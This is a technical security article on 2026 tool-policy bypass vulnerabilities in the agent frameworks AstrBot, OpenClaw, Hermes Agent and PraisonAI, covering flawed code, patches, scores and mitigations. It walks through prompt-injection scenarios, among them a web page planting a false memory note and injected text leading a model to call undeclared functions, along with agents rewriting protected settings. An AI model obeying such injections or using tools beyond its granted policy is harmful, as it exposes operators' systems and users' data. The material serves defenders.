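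The new return value has to keep an empty set, which means no tools, distinct from `None`, which presumably means no restriction. If the later filter were rewritten as `if allowed_names:`, it would treat the two the same way, as the earlier `tools or default_tools` shorthand did, and the persona with `tools=[]` would get its search tools back. Developers who copy the fix into another version should test this case.

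For the handoff flaw, the patch changes where the sub-agent's tools come from. In simplified form, the old code did this:

```python
for tool in manager.func_list:
    if tool.active and not isinstance(tool, HandoffTool):
        subagent_tools.add(tool)
```

The new code uses the accessor that returns wrapped tools:

```python
handoffs = {t.name for t in manager.func_list
            if isinstance(t, HandoffTool)}
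for tool in manager.get_full_tool_set():
    if tool.active and tool.name not in handoffs:
        subagent_tools.add(tool)
```

The patch also changes how the function identifies handoff tools. The old version checked each object's type, so it could miss a wrapped handoff tool, which would have the wrapper's type, and allow the sub-agent to delegate further. The new version finds the handoff tools in the original list and excludes them by name. This would also exclude an unrelated tool with the same name, which might confuse an operator but would not give anyone extra access.

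The function call includes no persona, and the loop removes only handoff tools and inactive tools, so the code does not support SentinelOne's description of the new accessor as "persona-scoped". A sub-agent with a null `tools` field still gets all other tools, now with permission checks where AstrBot provides them, and can therefore have tools that the main agent lacks. This isn't necessarily a fault, because AstrBot is designed to give sub-agents their own tool selections, but restricting only the main agent does not restrict its sub-agents.

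### Whether the repair checks each call

The patch adds no general check at dispatch. Its effect on individual calls differs between the two flaws.

The persona repair corrects the list. It is better placed than the filter at the end of `sync_tools` in the toy example because it comes after all the known helpers. It will also cover any helper a developer later adds before that point, whereas the March repair would have needed a new condition in that helper.

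AstrBot also prepares the tool list for each request, so an error in the list does not last for the agent's lifetime, as it could in the toy example. But one request can involve several tool calls. Like the repeated filter in the toy example, AstrBot's filter misses any tool that later code adds, including between those calls.

The handoff repair restores per-call authorization. AstrBot attaches the wrapper earlier, but the wrapper checks the user's permission each time the agent uses the tool. The check is in the tool object instead of the dispatcher, and the result is the same as long as the agent holds the wrapped object.

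The new code still reads `func_list` to find the names of handoff tools, so the unguarded objects remain available inside the program, and another function could repeat the mistake by using them. AstrBot could reduce that risk by wrapping tools when it registers them and keeping the originals out of shared lists. A check in the dispatcher would protect against more cases because it would apply no matter which object a developer had put in the list. However, it would need the original user's identity as well as the sub-agent's name.

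Agents may next need checks on a tool's arguments instead of its name. The release that lists AstrBot's persona fix also includes a separate fix that makes AstrBot check who owns a scheduled task, according to NewReleases' *github AstrBotDevs/AstrBot v4.26.0-beta.9*. A persona filter controls only whether an agent may use scheduling tools, so it cannot check whether the task the agent tries to change belongs to the person making the request.

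### Affected versions

The databases list AstrBot 4.25.0 to 4.25.5 as affected. OSV's *CVE-2026-17530* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, also includes the test release 4.26.0-beta.1. Its description says "up to 4.25.5", so it is unclear whether versions before 4.25.0 are affected. Versions without per-tool permissions had no wrapper to lose, but they also could not mark individual tools as admin-only. The absence of older versions from the list is not good evidence that they are free of the persona flaw.

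The release notes for 4.26.0-beta.9 list pull request 8786, so operators can use that release as a reference point for the fix. The notes describe AstrBot as now enforcing persona restrictions correctly in requests to the main agent, but they don't mention the sub-agent repair or the CVE numbers. An operator with admin-only MCP tools but no restricted personas could have read them and seen no reason to upgrade quickly.

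Both CVE records appeared on 27 July, 39 days after the merge. The persona issue had been public on GitHub, with a working demonstration, since 14 June, so anyone who waited for a CVE alert learned of it six weeks late. KBVsent, who maintains a fork of AstrBot, copied the fix into the fork on 13 July. Wiz's table of AstrBot flaws lists both as having no fix, although the text accompanying the table identifies the patch. An automated system that reads only the table could therefore wrongly report to an operator that no fix exists.

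Operators who cannot upgrade can turn off web search, proactive messaging and scheduled tasks to keep the helpers that run after the persona filter from adding tools. For the handoff flaw, Wiz recommends giving each sub-agent an explicit list of tools instead of null, and limiting access to the chat interface. The list should leave out admin-only tools so that the operator doesn't depend on the wrapper to block them.

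### Severity scores

Both flaws score 6.3 (medium) under CVSS 3.1, but 2.1 (low) under CVSS 4.0. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-17529* (2026) lists a score of 5.3 with the same CVSS 4.0 ratings. The exploit maturity rating probably explains the difference. CVSS 4.0 assumes that attackers are already using a flaw unless the rater specifies otherwise. Here the rater recorded that only a published, working demonstration exists, which is less severe than the default and lowers the score from 5.3 to 2.1.

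*CVE-2026-17529* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives 2.1 as the base score. A base score should exclude exploit maturity, so 5.3 is the better figure to compare with other flaws' base scores.

The scores also don't reflect a difference between the two flaws. The ratings in OSV's *CVE-2026-17529* (2026) are identical to those for the handoff flaw, with low harm to AstrBot and none to other systems. These ratings are plausible for an unwanted web search but less so for the handoff flaw, since an admin-only MCP tool may change files, cloud resources or software releases outside AstrBot. The rater could not know which tools each operator had connected, so operators should check their own tools when deciding how urgently to update.

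There is no sign that attackers have used either flaw. Wiz reports an Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) score of about 0.36% for each, which is the estimated chance that someone will exploit the flaw within 30 days. This estimate applies to AstrBot installations in general. An operator with admin-only tools and many member accounts can check the logs for a handoff from a member's conversation followed by a call to one of those tools.

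## OpenClaw: one tool policy, several routes that skipped it

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat apps such as Telegram, Discord and Slack. It was formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, according to Trend Micro. Its agents can run shell commands, read and write files, use the network and send messages. A long-running program called the gateway receives the messages, starts the agents and applies the operator's tool policy.

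OpenClaw combines many separate tool policies, whereas AstrBot's persona filter was a single selection of tools. An operator can therefore restrict tools in finer detail, but every part of the program that starts an agent has to apply every policy. In 2026 the project fixed several flaws in which one part failed to do so. The best documented is CVE-2026-44998, in which OpenClaw added tools from add-on packages to an agent's list after the policy had filtered it.

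### Whom OpenClaw trusts

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* treats each gateway as one trust boundary, shared by a single operator or by a team whose members trust each other. OpenClaw's guidance in the spring described only the single-user case. Anyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools, so people who do not trust each other need separate gateways. OpenClaw's security policy also gives an installed plugin the same trust as any other code on the machine.

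Under this trust model, the project closes reports that assume hostile users on one gateway, and reports of prompt injection that involve no bypass of a policy, login or sandbox. It accepts tool-policy bypasses as vulnerabilities. The project tells operators to assume that someone can manipulate the LLM and to limit the damage in advance, and restricting tools is one of the main ways to do that. The tool policy therefore matters even on a gateway with one honest user, because that user's agent may still encounter prompt injection.

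### Nine policies and an owner-only rule

OpenClaw (2026), the project's source code as it stood on 18 April, resolves up to nine tool policies for each run.

| Layer | Policies | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | 1 | the base set of tools: `minimal`, `coding`, `messaging` or `full` |
| Provider profile | 1 | the base set for a particular model or its provider |
| Allow and deny lists | 4 | tools for all agents or for one agent, each with an optional version per provider |
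| Group policy | 1 | tools in a particular chat group |
| Sandbox policy | 1 | tools in sessions that run in an isolated environment |
| Sub-agent policy | 1 | tools for sub-agents |

A separate owner-only rule removes certain tools unless the person behind the request owns the installation. These tools include `gateway`, which manages the gateway itself, and `cron`, which schedules jobs.

According to *Tool Policy*, an independent guide to the source code, each layer filters the tools that the previous one left, and the runtime sends the definitions of the remaining tools to the model. A later layer cannot restore a tool that an earlier one removed. For example, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy*, adding `browser` to the sub-agents' allowlist has no effect under the `coding` profile because that profile lacks the tool. The operator has to add it at the profile stage with the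 `alsoAllow` setting. Sub-agents lose `gateway`, `cron` and `message` whatever the ordinary allowlists contain.

Within a layer, a denial overrides a permission, and a non-empty allowlist blocks every tool not on it. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* notes that the policy matches tools only by name. An agent that may use `exec`, the shell tool, can therefore still change files after the operator denies `write` and `edit`. OpenClaw's *Configuration — tool policy* warns that allowing `write` also enables `apply_patch`, another tool for changing files, on models that support it, but denying `write` does not block `apply_patch`.

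### How bundled tools got past the filter

A bundle is an add-on package, sometimes one made for Claude or Codex, that may contain skills, settings and MCP servers. OpenClaw's *Agents* change, which connected bundled MCP servers to agent runs, starts each server as a separate process. Bundled tools can also come through the Language Server Protocol (LSP), a standard that code-analysis programs use to offer functions such as finding where a variable is defined.

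Before the fix, OpenClaw prepared a run roughly as follows:

1. It worked out which policies applied, using the configuration, the agent, the model, the chat group, the sender and the session.
2. It created the core tools. These included file tools, which it confined to the workspace or sandbox if the settings required that, as well as shell tools, tools for the chat channel, OpenClaw's own tools and tools from plugins.
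3. It filtered this list through the policies and the owner-only rule.
4. It appended the tools from bundled MCP and LSP sources.
5. It gave the combined list to the model and let the agent start work.

The filter in step 3 worked, and it covered plugins because their tools were already in the list. The bundled tools arrived one step too late. Miggo, a security company that examined the patch, found that OpenClaw simply concatenated the two lists. In simplified form, the code before and after the fix looks like this:

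```python
core = apply_policies(core_tools)
tools = core + bundled_tools                    # before 2026.4.20
tools = core + apply_policies(bundled_tools)    # from 2026.4.20
```

Suppose an operator gives a group-chat agent the `minimal` profile and has also enabled a bundle whose MCP server provides `delete_note`. The profile removes the shell and file tools. If the operator tests the agent by asking it to run a command, it can't, but it still has `delete_note`. As with AstrBot's late helpers, only the late source's tools came back.

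The same concatenation occurred in two functions, one for normal runs and one for compaction. Compaction shortens a conversation, typically by replacing older messages with a summary. *Pi Agent Runtime*, from the same independent guide, describes it as one way OpenClaw recovers when a conversation exceeds the model's input limit. The compaction function assembled its own tool list, so fixing only the function for normal runs would have left the flaw in compaction, where it would have appeared only in long conversations.

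### A "local" bypass

The project's advisory, which OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026) reproduces, gives two preconditions for the bypass. The operator must have configured a bundled MCP or LSP source, whose tools could then be appended, and must have set a policy that should have blocked at least one of those tools.

The advisory calls the flaw a "local agent policy-enforcement bypass, not an unauthenticated remote gateway compromise", which fairly describes what an outsider gained. The flaw did not let anyone log in to a gateway, and the extra tools came from software the operator had chosen to install. Under the trusted-operator model, anyone who could message the agent already had its authority.

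The term "Local" fits a potential attacker less well. A stranger without an account on the machine could send an email that the agent reads, and a prompt injection in that email could exploit the flaw to call a tool the operator had denied. The project accepts such a report under its own rules because it combines prompt injection with a policy bypass. The harm would depend on the bundled tool, ranging from a nuisance with `delete_note` to something more serious with a tool that deploys software.

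VulnCheck's *Tool Policy Bypass via Bundled MCP/LSP Tools* (2026), the official CVE record, describes attackers appending restricted tools to the effective tool set. According to the advisory and the patch, OpenClaw's code appended them on every run that met the preconditions, whether or not an attacker was involved. The record gives a CVSS 4.0 score of 2.3, while the advisory gives 4.8, and their CWE labels also differ. The record credits the researcher zsx, Keen Security Lab as coordinator, and a tool called qclawer. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it added its assessment on 11 May.

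### The repair in 2026.4.20

The patch adds a function, `applyFinalEffectiveToolPolicy`, and calls it on the bundled tools before merging them, in both normal runs and compaction. The function applies the profiles, the global, agent and group policies, the owner-only rule, and the sandbox and sub-agent policies, so bundled tools are subject to the same restrictions as core tools.

Despite its name, OpenClaw's final pass filters only the bundled tools, whereas AstrBot's repair filters the complete list. OpenClaw then merges the bundled tools with core tools that have already been through the policy. If a developer later adds a third source and appends its tools after the merge, the repair will not filter them. Like AstrBot's persona repair, it corrects the list that the model receives but adds no check when a tool runs.

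The same patch fixed a second flaw, in a gateway method for message actions. The method accepted a `senderIsOwner` flag from the caller, so a caller without administrator rights could set the flag and reach owner-only tools. The gateway now checks that the caller has administrator rights before it honours the flag. MITRE's example of a medical-records website has the same flaw, because the site trusts a role stored in the user's cookie.

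A policy filter also fails if an agent can change the policy. OpenClaw's release notes for 2026.4.20 list a separate change that stops agents from using the `gateway` tool to rewrite protected settings, including tool and sandbox settings for individual agents. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* explains that this protection relied on a denylist maintained by hand, which had not kept up with the configuration format. New sensitive settings were therefore writable until developers added them to the list.

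The release notes omit the new policy pass, so an operator who read only the notes would have missed it. The flaw became public on 21 April, and the CVE record appeared 20 days later.

Some operators probably noticed the fix because tools disappeared. In sandboxed sessions, bundled MCP tools now need an entry such as `bundle-mcp` in the sandbox allowlist, so setups that had worked only because of the flaw would stop working. The diagnostic command `openclaw doctor` detects a missing entry for servers in the main configuration, but not yet for servers from bundles. In the current version, the `coding` and `messaging` profiles allow bundled MCP tools without a separate entry, so operators who want to exclude them have to deny them explicitly. Operators can confirm that a denied tool is gone by checking the gateway log, which records each tool that a policy step removes.

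### Three other routes around the policy

**Write access that reached owner-only tools.** Some gateways issue tokens with limited rights, which may, for example, let a caller send work to an agent but not administer the gateway. CVE-2026-32051 let callers with the `operator.write` right use the owner-only tools `gateway` and `cron` through an agent run. They could have the agent perform administrative actions that their own token did not cover, much as AstrBot's members could reach admin-only tools through a sub-agent. NVD's *CVE-2026-32051 Detail* (2026) lists a CVSS 4.0 score of 8.7 and all versions before 2026.3.1 as affected. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's authorization mismatch allowed write-scope agent runs to reach owner-only tools* (2026), the fix enforces the owner-only rule consistently during agent runs and classifies tools more strictly by the rights they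 need.

The trusted-operator model does not rule this report out, even though every caller had a valid token. An advisory on a similar mismatch, which GitLab reproduces, explains that the project already distinguishes between write and administrator rights, so fixing a command that fails to enforce the distinction does not require a new boundary between hostile users.

**New sessions could avoid a denylist.** OpenClaw has an MCP entry point on the machine's loopback address, which programs use to reach other programs on the same machine. The entry point was supposed to have a denylist covering `exec`. In GHSA-qh2f-99mv-mrcf, a caller could avoid the denylist by starting a new session through this entry point, and the session could then run more commands than the entry point should have permitted. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) gives a CVSS 3.1 score of 7.3 and lists every version before 2026.5.12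 as affected. It dates the advisory 2 July, although the fixed version's number places that release in May. Corgea's *OpenClaw* reproduces the project's advice for operators who cannot upgrade, which is to limit the entry point to trusted operators.

OpenClaw also has a `toolsAllow` setting that limits which tools a single run can use. The ClickClack agent-mode dispatch feature could bypass this limit, so a less trusted caller might get actions that required stronger authorization. VulnCheck's *Authorization Bypass via agent-mode dispatch* (2026) scores the flaw, CVE-2026-62209, at 7.6 under CVSS 4.0 and 8.1 under CVSS 3.1. It affects versions from 2026.5.10-beta.1 up to the fix in 2026.6.5. The record doesn't describe the faulty code or how the patch changed it, so it is more useful for deciding whether to upgrade than for drawing lessons about design.

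### Repairing one route at a time

In order of the fixed versions, the four repairs are these:

| Fixed version | Made public in 2026 | Route | Restriction missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026.3.1 | 2 March | agent runs started by callers with write access | owner-only rule |
| 2026.4.20 | 21 April | bundled MCP and LSP tools | any configured tool policy |
| 2026.5.12 | 2 July | sessions started through the MCP loopback | denylist for `exec` |
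| 2026.6.5 | 30 June | ClickClack agent-mode dispatch | `toolsAllow` |

The loopback flaw already existed when the developers wrote the April repair, which covered bundled tools but not this route. The ClickClack flaw came later, affecting only versions from 2026.5.10-beta.1 onwards, so that repair could not have prevented it. Fixing each known route does not address older routes that nobody has examined, or new routes written by developers who do not know every rule.

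Version 2026.3.1 made the owner-only rule consistent, but version 2026.3.2 had to fix another way around it. OSV's *Missing Owner Flag Validation in Discord Voice Transcript Handler* (2026) explains that the code for Discord voice conversations did not pass on whether the speaker was the owner, and that the missing value defaulted to true. Anyone in the voice channel could reach owner-only tools. If the default had been to deny access, the same omission would only have locked the owner out of a few tools.

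A check at dispatch can fail in this way too, as it did with OpenClaw's skill commands, which invoke packaged instructions for an agent. OpenClaw can run a hook, which is code that checks or records a tool call, before each call. Corgea describes how skill commands could skip that hook. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62225* (2026) covers a bypass of the tool policy itself, also in skill commands, in versions before 2026.5.18.

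The project's approach of patching one route at a time is defensible. A small patch is quick to write, test and release, whereas moving every feature onto a shared path could take months and break things. The routes also differ for good reasons, since a chat message has a sender, an automated run may have only a token, and a voice channel has several speakers. Each route would still have to supply the right principal to a shared check. Such a check would not have prevented the Discord flaw, because it would have received "owner" and correctly allowed the call.

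The repeated fixes show that the number of places where developers can forget to enforce a rule grows with both routes and rules. The notes for OpenClaw 2026.5.12-beta.1 describe a new set of rules for individual senders and list "global, agent, group, core, bundled, and plugin tool surfaces" as places where it applies. Every new route now has to enforce these rules too. The fixes don't show that OpenClaw's developers are more careless than others, since the program is popular, its advisories are public, and researchers look where there are many users.

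Any stable OpenClaw version from 2026.6.5 onwards should contain all four repairs in the table, so operators don't have to track each fix separately. Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) lists version 2026.11.3 on 10 November.

### A limit that OpenClaw checks at execution

OpenClaw has since added an optional control, `tools.gatewayPolicy`, in which whoever deploys the gateway lists the exact tools that models may use. The setting rejects wildcards and group names, and an empty list permits no tools. For a tool with several actions, the deployer must also list the permitted actions, so an agent could be allowed to change a session's settings but not delete the session.

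The runtime enforces this limit when it builds the tool list and again when a tool runs. The second check comes after hooks and approval preparation, so a hook cannot turn a permitted request into a forbidden one unnoticed. Features that let the model search for tools or call them from code must stay within the same limit. This design is much closer to per-call authorization than the April repair. It would refuse a forbidden bundled tool even if future code added it to the list, provided the call went through the runtime's normal execution path.

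The control is off unless configured, and it doesn't cover Codex's native tools, arbitrary programs inside another agent harness, or direct administration by humans. The runtime copies the policy when it assembles the tools, so a stricter policy takes effect only after a restart, and work that began earlier keeps the old one. But when an agent requests a lasting configuration change, OpenClaw checks the current authority again just before making the change. To withdraw an ordinary tool under `tools.gatewayPolicy` during an incident, an operator should stop the running agents as well as edit the list.

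## Hermes Agent: a disabled memory tool that was added back at start-up

Hermes Agent is an open-source agent developed by the company Nous Research. It runs in a terminal, a desktop app, messaging apps and code editors. In *Hermes Agent*, Nous Research places it in the same category as OpenClaw. The agent keeps notes between conversations, so it can remember a user's preferences and projects.

In early August 2026 the vulnerability database VulDB published two CVE records about Hermes versions up to 0.16.0. CVE-2026-18976 concerns the setting that disables groups of tools, and CVE-2026-18993 concerns the group that contains the memory tool. Both records list files and components but do not describe the faulty code, so any account of the cause is partly inference.

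### Toolsets and the disabled list

Hermes sorts its tools into named groups called toolsets. For example, the `file` toolset contains four tools for reading, searching and changing files, and the `memory` toolset contains one tool, also called `memory`. Some toolsets combine others, and each MCP server gets its own toolset, according to Nous Research's *Toolsets Reference*.

Operators can choose toolsets for one session or for one platform, such as Telegram. To turn a toolset off everywhere, they list it under `agent.disabled_toolsets`:

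```yaml
agent:
  disabled_toolsets:
    - memory
    - web
```

Hermes applies this list after the platform settings. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Configuration* therefore states that a listed toolset is "always removed", even if a platform's saved settings still include it.

The runtime also checks whether each tool can work, for instance whether a program it needs is installed. If that check fails or crashes, the runtime leaves the tool out of the definitions it sends to the model, as Nous Research's *Tools Runtime* explains. This default is cautious, but the check only tests availability. Only the toolset lists record whether the operator wants the agent to have the tool.

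### Where the memory tools probably came in

NVD's *CVE-2026-18976 Detail* (2026) places the flaw in the function `get_tool_definitions`, in a file called `agent_init.py`, and names the affected component as the "disabled_toolsets Handler". INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18993* (2026) names the file `model_tools.py` and the component "Memory Toolset". Together these details suggest that start-up code added memory tools without consulting the disabled list. In invented code, that would look like this:

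```python
tools = get_tool_definitions(enabled, disabled)   # leaves out "memory"
tools += memory_tools()                           # ignores `disabled`
```

The first line filters correctly, but the second line undoes the filtering, much as OpenClaw appended bundled tools to a list it had already filtered.

A developer could have had a good reason to add memory tools separately. Hermes has a built-in `memory` tool, but operators can also choose an external memory provider, such as Mem0 or Honcho, which brings its own tools. Nous Research's *Memory Providers* lists four for Mem0, including `mem0_add` and `mem0_delete`. The tools vary by provider, so they don't fit easily into a fixed toolset. According to the current documentation, disabling `memory` also hides the provider's tools, which would close this gap.

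The start-up code may instead never have passed the disabled list to the filter, which would also fit the records. In that case every disabled toolset, including `terminal`, would have come back, and the flaw would be considerably worse. An operator still running 0.16.0 can check which explanation is right by disabling `memory` and an unrelated toolset, then looking at the tool definitions in the agent's requests to its model provider.

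### One defect or two

A single mistake in the start-up code could account for both CVE records, although VulDB's separate numbers and the different files and descriptions suggest two defects. The records have the same dates and severity ratings, and both cover versions up to 0.16.0. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-18993* (2026) also files the memory flaw under CWE-266, Incorrect Privilege Assignment, which NVD lists for the other flaw. If there was only one mistake, one record describes the restriction that failed and the other describes the tools it should have blocked.

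CVE-2026-18993 lists issues 46171 and 48181 and pull request 46185 as references. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, so the pull request came shortly after the first issue and well before the second. The later issue might report something the pull request missed, or another person might have run into the same fault. The records don't show which, but one defect reported twice seems slightly more likely than two separate defects.

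CWE-266 covers software that gives someone a privilege they should not have. That describes the start-up code adding the memory tools back, whereas CWE-863 would describe the faulty enforcement of the disabled list. Both labels are reasonable, but a search for agent flaws under CWE-863 alone will miss these two.

The records do not list a fixed version, and according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-18993* (2026), the CVE record offers no solution or workaround. Version 0.17.0, released on 19 June, about seven weeks before the records appeared, is the first release outside the affected range. The range may simply end at the last version the reporter tested, so operators who upgrade should still check that a disabled memory tool stays disabled after start-up.

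### Why an unwanted memory tool matters

A read-only tool can bring hostile text into a conversation, but the text normally stays there. The memory tool can carry it into later conversations.

Hermes keeps its built-in memory in two small files, one for the agent's own notes and one for the user's profile. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* explains that Hermes copies both into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, at the start of each session. The built-in memory tool can add, change and remove entries, but it has no read action because the entries are already in the prompt. Restoring the tool therefore gives the agent only the ability to write to memory.

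Suppose an operator has disabled the memory tool, Hermes has added it back at start-up, and the agent summarises a web page containing a prompt injection that tells it to save a note saying the user wants all reports copied to an outside address. Hermes writes the note to disk immediately but doesn't add it to the system prompt until the next session, so the user may not notice anything. In that session, the note appears among the user's real preferences, and the web page it came from is no longer in the agent's context.

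Sessions under the same Hermes profile share these files, so a note planted through a Telegram chat could influence a terminal session where the agent has more powerful tools. An attacker could also have the agent delete a useful note, such as a warning not to touch a production server.

The agent saves facts without being asked, so it can cause harm even when there is no attacker. A customer-service bot that is supposed to forget its customers could store one person's details and mention them to the next.

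Hermes scans new entries for signs of prompt injection and stolen credentials. The false preference about reports might well pass, because it reads like an ordinary request. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-45267* (2026) also lists a flaw in the scanner, CVE-2026-10223, for releases up to 2026.4.30. The `write_approval` setting is a stronger safeguard because it holds each write until a person approves it. The setting is off by default, and an operator who believes memory is disabled has little reason to enable it.

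Both flaws have the same CVSS 4.0 ratings as AstrBot's, including the base score of 5.3 in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18976* (2026). These ratings, like those for AstrBot's handoff flaw, are probably too low for an agent whose later sessions can send email or deploy software.

Hiding the memory tools does not necessarily turn off Hermes's memory. An active external provider receives each turn of the conversation automatically, without a tool call. The documentation describes the disabled list only as hiding tools and their accompanying guidance. Operators who want no memory should also set `memory_enabled` and `user_profile_enabled` to false, and turn off any external provider with `hermes memory off`.

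Another advantage of the two store settings is that enforcement doesn't have to depend only on which tools the model is offered. If an operator turns off the agent's notes but keeps the user profile, current versions still offer the memory tool, but they check the call's arguments and reject any write to the notes file.

### Blank Slate

In June 2026 Nous Research added a setup mode called Blank Slate, which starts an agent with only file tools and a terminal. MarkTechPost lists web access, the browser, code execution, vision, memory, delegation, scheduled jobs, skills, plugins and MCP among the features that stay off until the operator enables them. Blank Slate is one of three setup modes, so operators have to choose it.

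The mode writes two lists to the configuration file, as Digital Applied's *Hermes Blank Slate* (2026) describes. With the second list shortened, the result looks roughly like this:

```yaml
platform_toolsets:
  cli: [file, terminal]
agent:
  disabled_toolsets: [web, browser, memory, delegation]
```

The explicit list of enabled toolsets protects against changes in Hermes's defaults. Without it, a command-line agent uses the `hermes-cli` preset, which Nous Research can change in any release. If an update introduced a toolset called `payments`, a list of disabled toolsets written earlier would not block it, but the list of enabled toolsets would. Tools that the operator skipped at setup therefore stay off after `hermes update`.

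Blank Slate does not remove the likely cause of the memory flaw. Code that adds tools after the filter can still bypass the settings, even with a second list, and `disabled_toolsets: memory` is the setting that failed in 0.16.0. Digital Applied calls the protection "architectural" because the operator's choices are in a file on disk. The file preserves those choices across updates, but they have no effect on code that doesn't read it.

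Three other gaps remain:

- The enabled list applies to `cli`, the command line. An operator who later connects Telegram should give it an explicit list too, because its preset contains the same full set of tools as `hermes-cli`.
- The terminal is on. By default it runs commands directly on the user's machine with the user's own permissions, so an agent without the memory tool could still change the memory files with a shell command. Running the terminal in a container that cannot reach those files would prevent this.
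- Both lists contain toolsets instead of individual tools. If an update adds a tool to `file`, every agent with that toolset gets it.

Sub-agents could have been another way around tool restrictions. Digital Applied reports that version 0.17.0 pinned each worker agent's toolset to that of its assigned profile. The same release made the background review, which can save memories after a conversation turn, inherit the main agent's tool settings.

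### When a tool changes groups

The effect of disabling a toolset depends on which tools it contains, and Nous Research has changed the contents of `browser`. In a copy of the documentation from 18 April 2026, *Toolsets Reference* (2026), `browser` included `web_search`. In the current documentation, it omits `web_search` so that disabling `browser` cannot remove web search.

Hermes collects the tools from all enabled toolsets, then removes every tool that belongs to a disabled toolset. The following table assumes that an operator has enabled `browser` and `web`, which contains `web_search` and `web_extract`.

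| Toolset disabled | Tools left in April 2026 | Tools left now |
|---|---|---|
| `browser` | `web_extract` | `web_search`, `web_extract` |
| `web` | browser controls | browser controls |
| `search` (only `web_search`) | `web_extract`, browser controls | `web_extract`, browser controls |

In April, an operator who turned off the browser also lost web search, even though `web` was still enabled. The new grouping matches the toolset's name better and is probably what most operators expect.

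The change can still surprise someone who disabled `browser` to keep an agent off the web. After an update, that agent can search the web again, although nobody has edited its configuration and the filter works correctly. A per-call check that used the same toolset definitions would also allow the search.

Disabling both `web` and `browser` is not enough to keep an agent offline. The `x_search` toolset can search posts on X, an MCP server may fetch pages, and a shell command can download them. An operator who wants the agent offline has to consider what each tool can do, because no single toolset covers all internet access.

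A toolset name can also cover more tools than an operator intended. If an MCP server has the same name as a built-in toolset, such as `web`, Hermes applies the name to both. Disabling `web` then also removes the server's tools, which is the safer outcome, but enabling it admits every tool the server offers, including any its owner adds later.

Operators can use the `hermes tools` command to turn off individual tools on each platform. A tool disabled this way stays off even if its toolset is enabled, so moving it to another toolset should make no difference. Nous Research sets stricter limits for agents triggered by webhooks, which are automatic messages from other systems. The preset for these agents contains only `web_search`, `web_extract`, `vision_analyze` and `clarify`, with no access to the terminal, files, browser or memory.

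## PraisonAI: calls to tools the agent was never given

In PraisonAI, an agent's tool list was correct, but the runtime also ran functions that were not on it. Even an agent with no tools could execute a function that existed in the same program. PraisonAI fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-44339, in May 2026. The main flaws in AstrBot, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent were different because they put forbidden tools into the agent's tool list.

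PraisonAI is an open-source framework for building agents and teams of agents. Python developers can install the full package, `praisonai`, or only its core library, `praisonaiagents`. A separate package supports JavaScript and TypeScript. PraisonAI reports more than 2 million downloads and over 600 releases in the past year.

### How a tool name became a function

When a model requested a tool, PraisonAI searched for a function of that name in up to four places. It tried the agent's declared tools, then the tool registry, then the global names in its own tool-execution module. The last place was `__main__`, which in Python is the script that started the program. GCVE's *GHSA-GMJG-HV98-QGGQ* (2026) reproduces the code, which in simplified form did this:

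```python
def execute_tool(agent, name, args):
    if name in agent.denied:
        return "blocked"
    if agent.allowed is not None and name not in agent.allowed:
        return "not allowed"
    func = (find(agent.tools, name)
            or registry.get(name)
            or globals().get(name)
            or getattr(__main__, name, None))
    return func(**args)
```

The two `if` statements are the permission check. By default, `denied` was an empty set and `allowed` was `None`, so neither statement stopped a call.

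Suppose a shop's script gives an agent one tool, `get_order`. The script also defines `delete_customer`, which staff run by hand, and imports `rmtree`, a standard Python function that deletes a folder and its contents. The registry contains `search_docs`, which another agent uses.

| Name in the tool call | Where the runtime finds it | Offered to the model | Result before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
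| `get_order` | the agent's declared tools | yes | runs |
| `search_docs` | the tool registry | no | runs |
| `delete_customer` | `__main__` | no | runs |
| `rmtree` | `__main__` | no | runs |
| `issue_refund` | nowhere | no | error |

The table applies only if PraisonAI does not class any of these names as dangerous, since dangerous tools need approval. PraisonAI is very unlikely to class `delete_customer` as dangerous, because the shop's own developers wrote and named the function.

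A model normally requests only the tools it has been offered, but a prompt injection that mentions `delete_customer` could lead it to request that function. The attacker would have to know or guess the name, which is easy if the program's source code is public. A model could also generate the name of a real function by mistake.

Operators could not have found this flaw by inspecting the agent's requests to its model provider, a check that works for AstrBot and Hermes Agent. Those requests would contain only the definition of `get_order`, as the operator intended. Filtering the tool list again would not have helped either.

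The fallback to `__main__` was probably a convenience for short scripts, where a developer defines a function and expects the agent to find it by name. It also weakened restrictions on sub-agents. PraisonAI's current package page says a handoff gives the sub-agent only the intersection of the available tools. With the old lookup, a sub-agent running in the same process could still have called any function in the main script, even one missing from its tool list.

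### A default that the project's tests confirmed

Reading `None` as "allow all" was defensible in itself. The two sets appear to belong to a system of permission tiers that adds limits to an agent's declared tools, so an agent without a tier has no extra limits. That is safe if other code refuses undeclared tools. The lookup was the natural place to refuse them, but it kept searching when a tool was not among those declared.

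Two of the project's tests asserted this behaviour. One checked that a default agent's allowed set was `None`, and the other checked that a call to `my_custom_tool`, which the agent had not declared, passed the approval check. A developer who tightened the default would have seen these tests fail and might have concluded that the change was wrong.

In the researcher's demonstration, an agent with an empty tool list ran a function defined only in the main script. The demonstration used a stand-in approval system that approved every request, so by itself it proves only that the lookup was faulty. The second project test strengthens the evidence because it indicates that PraisonAI's own approval check also let undeclared names through.

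PraisonAI's *Allowed Tools* describes its whitelist as a way to prevent confusion by filtering which tools an agent can see. This is capability gating, and operators should not assume from it that the runtime blocks calls to hidden tools.

### Versions, score and repair

The fix is in `praisonai` 4.6.37 and `praisonaiagents` 1.6.37, and the advisory lists all earlier versions as affected. The faulty code is in the core library, `praisonaiagents`, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2915* (2026) lists only the full package, `praisonai`, so developers who installed only the library have to check for version 1.6.37 or later themselves.

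The flaw scores 8.6 (high) under CVSS 3.1. This rating assumes an attacker can reach the agent over a network without an account, as with a public chatbot. The risk is much lower for an agent that only its developer uses and that never reads outside text. As of 8 May, MITRE's *CVE-2026-44339* recorded a working demonstration but no attacks.

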